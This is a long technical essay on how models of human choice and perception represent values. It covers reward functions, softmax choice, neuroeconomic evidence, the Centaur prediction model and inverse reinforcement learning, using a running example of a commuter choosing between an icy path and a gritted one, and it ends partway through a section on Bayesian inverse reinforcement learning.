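# Representing human values in models of human behaviour and perception

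## Where could values appear in a model of a person?

A computational model of a person predicts what that person will choose, how they will judge something, or how they see a situation. Economists build such models to forecast demand, psychologists build them to explain behaviour, and AI researchers use them to train systems on human feedback. Some of these models contain an explicit quantity for what the person cares about, while others reproduce the behaviour without any part that represents values. Modellers who want to include values have to infer them from choices, comparisons or questionnaires, each of which can mislead.

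Few people who write about values say what they mean by the word. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Both figures are rough. Annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper gave a definition. The sample also grew out of four much-cited papers that rely heavily on preference data, which explains some of the reliance on preferences.

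### Four senses of "value"

Take a commuter who walks to work in winter. On each of 100 icy days she picks either a short path covered in ice or a longer one that the council has gritted, and she takes the short one 73 times. Suppose the time she saves is worth 2 units to her, she believes that her chance of slipping is p, and a slip would do her h units of harm. If the gritted path scores zero, the short path's advantage is

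2 − p × h

The 2 and the h are values in the plainest sense, because each is how much an outcome is worth to somebody. AI researchers usually represent this as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Economists call it utility, a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, "value" has a technical meaning unrelated to moral outlook. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, and the "value function" gives this total for every situation. The fork in the path, for example, brings the commuter no reward in itself, but it has a value in this sense because of where it leads.

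Psychologists often mean something broader by "value". In Shalom Schwartz's theory, a basic value is a broad, stable goal, such as security or achievement, that transcends specific actions and situations (Schwartz, 2022, *Understanding values*). The commuter's h concerns slipping on ice, but if she ranks security high, that might also show in her savings or her choice of job.

Finally, a value can be something worth wanting. An observer could establish beyond doubt that the commuter would risk a broken hip to save two minutes without settling whether she should. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They also object that AI researchers use the word "reward" for too many things: how desirable a state is in itself, how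 useful it is as a means to something else, a biological signal that drives learning, or simply a goal. A paper that switches between these meanings can appear to have measured what people ought to want when it has only fitted a model to what they did.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting for such choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in, and a starting state;
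- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

For the commuter, the states include the fork, each path, lying on the ice, and being at work. At the fork, her actions are "short" and "gritted". The transition function gives the real chance of a slip, which may differ from p, the chance she believes. The reward function includes 2 and h.

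The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still makes a difference. If the commuter has promised her husband to keep off the ice, the modeller must therefore include the promise in the state, or no reward function of this form can make her care about keeping it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use promises as an example of what reward functions miss without such careful engineering.

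A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The commuter's policy at the fork is 0.73 for "short" and 0.27 for "gritted". The value function then has an exact definition,

v_π(s) = E[R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … | start in s, follow π]

that is, the average sum of rewards that someone collects by starting in s and following the policy π. Many versions count later rewards for less than earlier ones.

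Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" states that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. For a robot this is a design decision, since an engineer picks the reward, but nobody picked the commuter's reward, so whether the hypothesis holds for her is an empirical question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it will often be false for people. They imagine someone choosing between life in a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good, which a single number cannot express. Even the simple formula 2 − p × h assumes that the commuter has already settled on an exchange rate between minutes and bruises.

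### Beliefs and the planner

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which state it is in, but people often don't. In these models, a belief is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. The commuter can't tell how slippery the path is, and p summarises her belief about it. Psychology has long distinguished beliefs from desires. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) write that beliefs define which states of the world are most probable, while desires define which are most valuable.

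Something has to turn beliefs and rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the planner. They begin with a decision process that has no reward function in it, since an observer can map the paths and the ice without knowing what the walker is after. The planner is then a function that takes in a reward function R and gives out a policy:

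planner(R) = π

The planner contains all of a person's good sense and biases. It also contains any mistaken belief about the ice, because the model has no separate place for beliefs. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah described a planning module that receives a model of the world as well as a reward function. If that is the person's own model of the world, beliefs become a separate input, and one can ask whether the commuter misjudges the ice or judges the risk correctly but reasons badly about it. For modelling people, it is more useful to define a planner in this wider way, as the process, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function and beliefs into a policy.

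### Softmax choice

A perfect planner would send the commuter down the short path every day, provided 2 − p × h is above zero and stays the same. She goes on 73 days out of 100. Modellers usually allow for such wavering with softmax choice, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and dividing by the sum over all the actions turns the right-hand side into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every U changes nothing, because it cancels in the division, which is why the gritted path can score zero. With two options the rule becomes

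P(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2 − p × h)))

If β is 1, a share of 73% implies an advantage of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. With only a hundred days of data, the 95% confidence interval for that advantage is wide, from about 0.55 to 1.45.

The parameter β controls how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0, the commuter takes each path half the time. If the short path has an advantage of 1, she takes it 88% of the time at β = 2 and over 99% of the time at β = 5. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes softmax as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers normally set a single fixed β to represent how noisy the feedback is overall.

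*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form. Suppose a modeller knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some margin ε. Many policies fit that description, but the one with the highest entropy, roughly the most random, adds no further assumption about the person. That policy is softmax, with a lower β for a larger margin. The commuter would earn 1 unit a day by always taking the short path. Her actual policy earns 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73, which is also the value of the fork in the reinforcement-learning sense, so her margin is 0.27.

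This is a good argument for softmax as a default for the ignorant modeller, but it gives no evidence that people actually err in this way. Softmax also has a property that looks plainly wrong for people. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the council painted a line down the middle of the icy path and counted it as two paths, the walker's real options would be unchanged, but softmax would give each half the old odds against the gritted path, and the predicted share of icy walks would rise from 73% to 84%.

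### The chain from seeing to acting

These pieces form a chain. The commuter notices some things about the morning and misses others. What she notices shapes her beliefs, and the planner combines those beliefs with what she values to produce an action.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) includes most of this chain in a model of how people infer what others see, believe and want. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watched the animation concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck, though the scene didn't contain one. The model reached the same conclusion. It assumes that the student sees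 whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by the rules of probability, and chooses each step by softmax, with a small penalty for every step. It then infers the beliefs and desires that best explain his path.

The researchers also tested the model with links removed. Across 73 scenarios, the full model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with 16 participants' average judgements of the student's desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of his beliefs. When the model assumed that he always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so leaving out beliefs also made the estimates of his desires worse. When it assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked, the results were about as poor (0.75 and 0.10). A simple rule based on his movements alone nearly matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but did worse than all the other versions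 on desires (0.62). All these numbers measure agreement with onlookers' judgements of an animated figure, not how well the model would predict where a real student would eat.

Even the full model leaves out attention, since the modelled person notices everything in their line of sight. A real commuter can miss a visible sign saying that the short path is closed. Attention is also hard to place in the chain, because *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* cites robust evidence both that people look longer at options they value more and that they tend to choose the options they look at longer. Attention could be modelled as an action, since Sutton and Barto allow actions that direct an agent's focus and states that are entirely mental, but few models of everyday choice do this.

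A model of a person can also leave out values. In imitation learning, a modeller fits the policy directly to the observed actions and infers no reward function. For the commuter, the modeller would store only the figure 0.73.

A modeller can also represent values in more detail than a reward function does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose splitting a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options under several distinct concepts, such as punctuality and safety, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and only then decides. If the model produced a single number for each path, it would do so in the second stage. They offer this as a research proposal, and it would need richer data than a record of 73 short walks, which contains no information about the separate evaluations behind them.

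### What a model of a person is for

In principle, a complete description of the commuter's atoms would predict her behaviour best. It would contain no wants or beliefs, and nobody could measure it or compute with it. Any usable model simplifies, and what it can leave out depends on its purpose. There are at least four purposes, and they require different simplifications.

The most obvious use for a model of a person is prediction. A shop wants to know what customers will buy, and a clinic wants to know who will finish a course of antibiotics. If the weather stays the same, it is hard to predict tomorrow's walk better than the 73% figure does, even though that figure doesn't represent the person's values.

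People also use models of humans to choose good actions. Developers train language models to predict text, but users want them to write well. For these uses, a model that predicts people accurately can be worse because it reproduces their mistakes. If the short path is better for the commuter by 1 unit, a navigation app that copied her choices would send her the worse way on 27 days out of 100. To choose well for her, the app needs her reward function and a better planner than hers.

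Sometimes the aim is for parts of a model to correspond to the ordinary words people use to describe someone. For example, the commuter's colleagues might say that she is impatient, or that she cares more about being on time than about a few bruises. Most attempts to learn human values have this aim, at least tacitly. But a model could reproduce everything the commuter does, including her remarks about what she wants, even if what people call "wanting" is spread over a dozen components that sometimes conflict. There can still be practical reasons to require a recognisable part. A firm that must not let a certain trait affect its decisions may need to represent that trait explicitly in order to exclude it.

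Scientists want to understand how the mind works. They can learn from a causal explanation of habit or memory even if it is too imprecise to run on a computer, which would make it useless to the shop and the app. They may learn very little from a large network that predicts choices extremely well.

The same mathematics often serves several of these purposes. For example, softmax can predict actions from a known reward function or estimate the reward function from observed actions, so weaknesses in one use can affect the other. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if softmax can't explain people's behaviour even when their reward is known, we shouldn't expect it to infer the right reward from their behaviour. The paper's alternative model, which allows for people who repeatedly make the same mistake, predicted human behaviour better in its experiments. The paper left the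 question of whether the model would also infer rewards better to future work.

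## Can behaviour be predicted without representing values?

Predicting the commuter's walks from the 73% figure alone achieves little, because the figure covers only one person at one fork in one kind of weather. But some neuroscientists suspect that brains often choose in much the same way, and a model published in 2025 predicts people's choices across 160 experiments although nobody built values into it. The main argument for representing values concerns what happens when a person's circumstances change.

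### Choosing without a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that a brain chooses by giving each option a number and picking the option with the higher one. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, assume that it does. In their view, the numbers are a common currency that puts oranges, cars and afternoons off on a single scale, and an option keeps its number whatever else is on offer. The number here is the worth of a single thing, like the reward R, and not the expected total of future rewards. Hayden and Niv accept that a brain may be able to work out such numbers when it has to, but they deny that it does so by default.

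Economists don't have to settle whether brains represent values, because a model with utilities in it may predict well even if no brain contains any. Milton Friedman compared people to a billiards player who makes his shots as if he knew geometry. Still, if people choose by some other process, a model of that process might predict better. For example, someone looking for a flat could take the one that is best on the feature they care about most. Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies in which people choose what information to uncover. Participants tend to look at all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, which would be an odd way to add up the value of each option.

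Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, turned this idea into an exact rule for choosing between gambles. When neither gamble can lose money, the rule is:

1. Compare the smallest amounts the two gambles can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest amount on offer, take the gamble with the larger minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance of its minimum.
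3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger maximum.

A chooser offered either £3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of £4,000 first compares the minimums, which are £3,000 and nothing. They differ by far more than £400, so the chooser stops at this first step and takes the certain money. If both chances are cut to a quarter of their original values, the choice is between a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. Both minimums are then zero. The chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the choice, so the chooser goes to the third step and takes the gamble on £4,000.

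Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people choose this way in both cases, which is inconsistent with expected utility theory. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the certain £3,000 means that U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × U(3,000) > 0.2 × U(4,000), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of £3,000 to a 20% chance of £4,000. The heuristic predicts both choices correctly without assuming that the chooser calculates what a gamble is worth. It still includes some preferences, since it assumes that people want more money and better odds, but it doesn't specify how much of one they would give up for the other.

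Without an exchange rate between payoff and probability, choices can be circular. Suppose three gambles offer a 30% chance of £5.00, a 36% chance of £4.50 and a 42% chance of £4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ in probability by only six percentage points, so the heuristic selects the larger payoff: £5.00 over £4.50, and £4.50 over £4.00. The first and last differ by twelve points, so it selects the more probable £4.00 over £5.00. Assigning each gamble a single number cannot reproduce this pattern.

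The rule also makes some very poor predictions. It predicts that someone offered either £10.50 for certain or a 99% chance of £100 will take the £10.50, because the minimum outcomes differ by more than £10. Restricting the rule to hard choices between gambles of similar worth would require the chooser to tell which choices are hard, and the obvious way to do that is to estimate roughly what each gamble is worth. So heuristics that are meant to work without values may still depend on a rough valuation when someone decides whether to use them.

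Hayden and Niv also object that values are hard to measure. Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers infer it from choices, which also reflect where people looked and which button they pressed last. Different ways of eliciting a value give different answers, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to propose that people construct preferences when someone asks for them. A modeller can accommodate these differences by letting values depend on recent history, so that an apple is worth a different amount after an orange than after a pear. But the explanation becomes circular if some such value can be found to fit any choice, because the value then adds nothing to a record of recent history.

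### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Some reinforcement learning algorithms also do without option values, by adjusting a policy directly. In the "actor-critic" method, the critic estimates how much reward to expect in the present situation, and the actor stores a tendency to take each action. That tendency rises when the action turns out better than the critic's estimate and falls when it turns out worse.

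Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor could end up with the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always take the third action, which is an optimal policy. But anyone who read the weights as values would badly misjudge the animal's preferences, because the fourth action, which yields 3 drops, has the same weight as the first, which yields 1. The critic's estimate doesn't help, because it covers the whole situation and doesn't separate the actions. Still, the model avoids values less than it seems to. The critic needs a number for each reward, and if the rewards are of different kinds, something has to put them on one scale. Hayden and Niv concede a version of this, but add that the scale needn't be as consistent as economists require.

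In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, and tended to choose the one from the losing pair. Learning what each option pays would not explain this choice, but learning to prefer one option and avoid the other within each pair would. A model with values can also explain the result if it scores each outcome against the average for its pair. However, its values then depend on the alternatives, which values in a common currency are not supposed to do.

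### What recordings and lesions show

In reply, neuroeconomists first point to cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's group recorded from these cells in monkeys choosing between juices in varying amounts. Some cells' firing tracked the value of one offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked the value of the chosen offer. A circuit for comparing values would need these signals as its inputs and outputs.

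Correlations of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem. Hayden and Niv illustrate this with a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout checks only three or four of them, and does it badly, then returns to advertise the site and compete with other scouts for followers. A scientist who recorded the scouts would find signals that correlate with the quality of each site, although no scout has worked out that quality. In the brain, too, attention and arousal rise with the worth of an offer. Some early recordings also showed cells whose response to an option was stronger or weaker depending on the alternative, which looks more like a preference than a value. The evidence on this last point is mixed. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes the value cells as keeping the same code regardless of the alternatives.

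Evidence from interventions is harder to explain away. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, showed two monkeys two juice offers in turn and passed a very weak current into the orbitofrontal cortex during one of them. Current during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, made its choices more erratic but left the exchange rate between the juices about the same. Current during the first offer had no such effect. In an earlier study, the group had used stronger currents and pushed choices towards whichever juice came in the wider range of amounts. That fits a value signal, because the cells spread their firing over the range on offer, so the same extra firing represents more value when the range is wide.

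Results from switching the area off are less consistent. According to Ballesta and colleagues, mice in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice or licking on one side. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues had earlier silenced the outer part of the area in rats, and in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) they silenced the inner part. Neither changed the rats' economic choices, though silencing the inner part did disrupt a different task. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested people with damage to a region that includes part of this cortex. These people chose more variably among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, but they did not form circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to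 A.

The stimulation results make it likely that monkeys compare something like values in these tasks. But working out an exchange rate is useful when a session consists of about 400 choices between two juices, so Hayden and Niv could still be right about what brains do by default. They also proposed a stricter test. If cells encode value, two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had tried it.

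### Centaur

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can answer this question without examining the brain. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on psychology experiments rewritten as text. The training data covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response. Its builders did not specify a reward function or a planner.

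They held back a tenth of the participants and scored the model on them by negative log-likelihood. The score is the average, over all choices, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower is better. Giving each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69. The commuter's 73% figure scores about 0.58 on her walks.

| Model | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
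|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a specialised model to compare. Many of these models represent values explicitly. Prospect theory, for example, assigns each gamble a subjective value, and reinforcement-learning models update a value for each option as they learn. Others, such as a model that categorises objects by their similarity to remembered examples, do not represent values. The gap between 0.44 and 0.56 is therefore the difference between one large model and a mix of small ones, only some of which represent values.

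The comparison also favoured Centaur because Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's input includes each person's earlier choices, so its predictions can reflect that person's caution or preference for the left-hand button. The comparison would be fairer if the specialised models could adjust to each individual too. I expect this would narrow the gap, though we can't tell from these figures by how much.

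Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training data. Centaur had trained on a well-known task in which people choose between spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure. When the story was changed to one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised learning model scored 0.61 (lower is better). The next task, Maggie's farm, had three options, while the training data held tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. On logical reasoning, a subject kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and plain Llama scored 1.92. That improvement amounts to giving the answer each person chose a probability of only about 19%, up from 15%.

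### Prediction and explanation

Cognitive scientists objected quickly, mostly to the suggestion that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a path to a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They argue that Centaur's method rules out very little, because the same training would just as readily fit invented data in which memories become easier to recall as time passes, a pattern that a theory of memory would rule out. Binz and colleagues showed that the finished model predicts people much better than it predicts artificial players of the same economic games (64% against 35% correct). But that result reflects what the training data contained, and doesn't answer the objection to the method.

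Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine match human behaviour and assumes it uses the same process as humans. They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task's structure, without training them on human choices in it, and got fits comparable to Centaur's. If quite different systems can match people about equally well, a good match is weak evidence of what goes on inside any of them.

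None of this counts against Centaur as a predictor. A shop that wants to know what customers will buy can ignore it. But it matters to scientists and to anyone deciding how far to trust the model in situations unlike its training data, because knowing the mechanism is one of the few ways to tell in advance where a prediction will fail.

### Do small models rediscover values?

Centaur is too large to inspect easily. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead trained networks with as few as one unit. After each choice, the network takes in what the subject did and whether a reward followed, updates the number held in each unit, and gives a probability for each option next time. Networks of one to four units outperformed more than 30 standard models at predicting animals' choices. Predicting people's choices took more units,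 usually 5 to 20. The networks have far more adjustable parameters than the standard models, and without other subjects' data they needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to outperform them.

With so few units, one can plot how each number changes and check whether it behaves like a value. Ji-An and colleagues did this for a monkey choosing between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds swapped without warning. In the one-unit network, the number rose after a reward for one option and fell after a reward for the other. A surprising reward changed it a lot. This resembles a standard model that learns values from experience, but a single number can record only which option the monkey favours and how strongly, not whether both options are good or both are poor.

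The two-unit network can store a value for each option, and its units mostly behaved like such values. But when an option went unrewarded, its number drifted towards the other option's number. A value should drift towards the reward the option gave, which in this case is zero, whereas a preference fading into indifference would drift towards the alternative. With this drift added, an ordinary value-learning model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. So the hidden variables respond to rewards much as values would, but they fade more like Hayden and Niv's relative preferences.

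A language model can also write the psychological model as a short program. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) tried this in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. In each run, the language model proposed programs and revised those that best fitted people's choices, producing 200 candidates. On tasks of planning, learning and memory, the best programs matched or beat the standard models. In the learning task, the standard model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The best program instead has one learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options decay, but it still keeps a value for every option. This is only weak evidence that values are the natural solution, because the language model was presumably trained on a good deal of psychology and some of the searches started from a value-learning model.

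The same work suggests that judging models by fit alone can be misleading. Kwon and colleagues normally reject programs that break the rules, for instance by using the choice they are supposed to predict. When they removed this check, along with a step that prunes redundant parameters, the average score on the planning task improved from 221 to 158 in one condition (lower is better), but some of the best-scoring programs probably broke the rules.

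Some behaviour can be modelled without representing values. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied mistakes on puzzles in which people infer a hidden rule from coloured grids. They searched for small edits to a correct program that would reproduce each person's wrong answer, and succeeded for about half of the mistakes. The programs contain rules about shapes and colours but no preferences. Presumably everyone wanted to solve the puzzle, so differences in what people wanted explain little about their mistakes. However, the search used each wrong answer to find a program, so the method reconstructs mistakes rather than predicting them.

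Whether a model contains values can also depend on how it is written. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable model of people choosing between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts. The best version mixes two heuristics: counting the good ratings, and following the most reliable expert who rates the products differently. In the equations, each heuristic gives each product a score, which goes into softmax. The second heuristic weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the most reliable expert outweighs the other three together. Psychologists call this a heuristic, but its score takes the same place in softmax as utility does in the commuter's formula.

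### When circumstances change

The strongest reason to include values in a model is that they should carry over to new situations. If the council spreads sand on the short path and halves the chance of slipping, we can't predict the commuter's new choices from the 73% figure alone, but we can with a model of her values. With β at 1 and the time saved worth 2 units, her old choices implied that p × h was about 1. Halving p raises the short path's advantage from about 1 to 1.5, so softmax predicts that she will take it 82% of the time. This assumes that she notices the sand and minds falling as much as before.

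*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the economists' version of this argument. A "reduced-form" model summarises behaviour and can predict the effect of a policy if the policy has varied enough in the past. A "structural" model estimates people's preferences, which is hard, and then works out what people with those preferences would do under new rules.

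Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had varied so little that researchers could not learn from past data what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax, using a structural model of how people own and trade cars, and simulated the market under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Researchers could not have worked out who would be better off from a model without preferences. The simulations illustrate what a structural model can be used for, but only a real reform could test its predictions.

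Preferences don't always carry over, either. Hayden and Niv give the example of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by supposing that extra money matters less to people the more they have. But a utility curve that flattens fast enough to fit what people will pay for this game doesn't fit their choices elsewhere. If values estimated in one setting apply only there, a structural model that uses them in a new setting will give a precise but wrong answer.

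Maggie's farm looks like a case of this. The specialised model learned its parameters on a task with two options, and they transferred badly to three, while Centaur, which has no built-in values, did well. This result counts strongly against the idea that explicit values guarantee good generalisation. However, the specialised model was trained only on the most similar experiment, whereas Centaur was trained on all 160, including some with more than three options. Centaur was in effect interpolating between cases in its training data, which contained plenty of what Rawat and Rust call historical variation.

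More importantly, when Centaur predicts someone's tenth choice on Maggie's farm, it already has the first nine, whereas the economists in the Danish case had no purchases made under the new tax. Changing spaceships into carpets also leaves the payoffs the same, so it tests whether a model can still predict choices when the story changes, but gives little evidence about whether it can predict a response to new incentives. A closer test would give both kinds of model a person's choices under one set of payoffs, change the payoffs, and score only the first choices afterwards. Until someone runs this test, Centaur's results weaken the argument for representing values where the training data cover similar changes, but do little to weaken it for unprecedented changes.

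### Values that nobody put in

Training may have led Centaur to represent value even though its builders put in no variable for it, so we can't conclude that it predicts people without representing values. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, and millions of the choices in the later training depended on rewards. Tracking how good each option is for the person choosing could well help a network predict such choices. If Centaur does this, its success on new tasks might even be an example of values carrying over from one task to another.

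A correlation isn't enough to show whether Centaur represents values. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity predicts people's brain activity better than Llama's does, both in the magic-carpet task and in an abstract version of it, but this doesn't identify a value in either the network or the brain. Hayden and Niv's warning that anything that influences choice will correlate with value applies to artificial units as much as to neurons. In a better experiment, similar to the one on monkeys, researchers would find a variable that might represent an option's worth, raise it artificially, and check whether the predicted choices shift as they would if the option had really improved. The same variable should track the worth of different kinds of reward, and two small rewards should change it about as much as one reward of their combined size. Binz and colleagues leave the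 study of Centaur's internal representations to future work.

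## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer values from behaviour?

To predict how the commuter would respond to sand on the path, we needed a reward function for her. One equation was enough to find it, because she had two options and only one step to plan. The average car journey in the data behind Google Maps covers about a hundred road segments, and every turn changes which roads the driver can take next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for finding a reward function that would explain behaviour in cases like that. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for good behaviour given a reward function.

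### The basic loop

Most versions of IRL go through the same steps:

1. Choose features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action, such as minutes of driving or the number of left turns. The reward is usually a weighted sum of them, R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, with unknown weights θ.
2. Assume a planner, such as perfect optimisation or softmax choice.
3. Guess the weights and work out how someone with those weights and that planner would behave.
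4. Compare this prediction with what people did.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and go back to step 3.

The modeller takes the first two steps before fitting anything, and the result depends heavily on both. If the short path crosses a windy bridge and the modeller hasn't recorded the wind, the commuter's dislike of wind will end up in some other weight or look like noise. Step 3 usually takes the most computation, because it means solving a planning problem again for every new guess.

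The commuter's choice needs only one feature, f, which is 1 for the short path and 0 for the gritted one. With β still at 1, the weight θ is the short path's overall advantage, the 2 − p × h from earlier. Because there is only one weight, the method cannot separate her impatience from her fear of falling.

### Assuming perfect choices

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its modern form. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Then a policy that takes action a* in state s is optimal if, for every state s and every alternative action a,

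Σ T(s′ | s, a*) v(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where both sums run over the possible next states s′, and v is the value function of the observed policy. In words, the observed action must lead to situations at least as good, on average, as any other action would. Since v is itself a weighted sum of the rewards, these conditions are linear inequalities, which computers handle easily.

However, R = 0 satisfies all of these conditions. If the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. A modeller can rule this out by requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one, but rewards very close to zero still meet this requirement. For example, if the commuter took the short path every day, any θ above zero would fit, even a millionth of a unit.

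Ng and Russell therefore chose among the solutions by picking the reward function under which the observed action beats the next best by the largest total margin. Their method also caps the size of the rewards and can subtract a penalty that favours small ones. For a commuter who always takes the short path, it sets θ to the modeller's cap, or to zero if the penalty is heavy enough. The method gives a definite answer, but in this case the modeller's settings determine it entirely.

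The commuter's actual record is a bigger problem for this approach. A perfect planner mixes two actions only when they are exactly equally good, so taking 73 short walks and 27 long ones is optimal only if θ = 0. But that reward function fits any other split just as well.

### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

For some purposes, it isn't necessary to identify the right reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine to perform a task as well as an expert. They gave the example of driving, where it is hard to write down how the various aims trade off but easy to find someone who can demonstrate the task.

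They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The average reward from any policy is then

θ₁ × (average total of f₁) + θ₂ × (average total of f₂) + …

If the machine's average feature totals equal the expert's, the two earn the same average reward, whatever weight the reward gives each feature. One algorithm searches for policies that bring the machine's totals close to the expert's. It guarantees that the machine will do nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if nobody learns what that standard is.

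The guarantee covers copying the expert, so it helps little when the goal is to improve on the expert, as it was for the commuter's navigation app.

Matching totals also doesn't determine the behaviour. Suppose the walk to work has two icy stretches, each with a gritted way round, and a walker crosses one stretch a day on average. He might cross exactly one every day, or both one day and neither the next. The totals are the same, so Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer either pattern when predicting what he will do tomorrow.

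### Allowing for imperfect choices

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), stopped looking for a single answer. Their method starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

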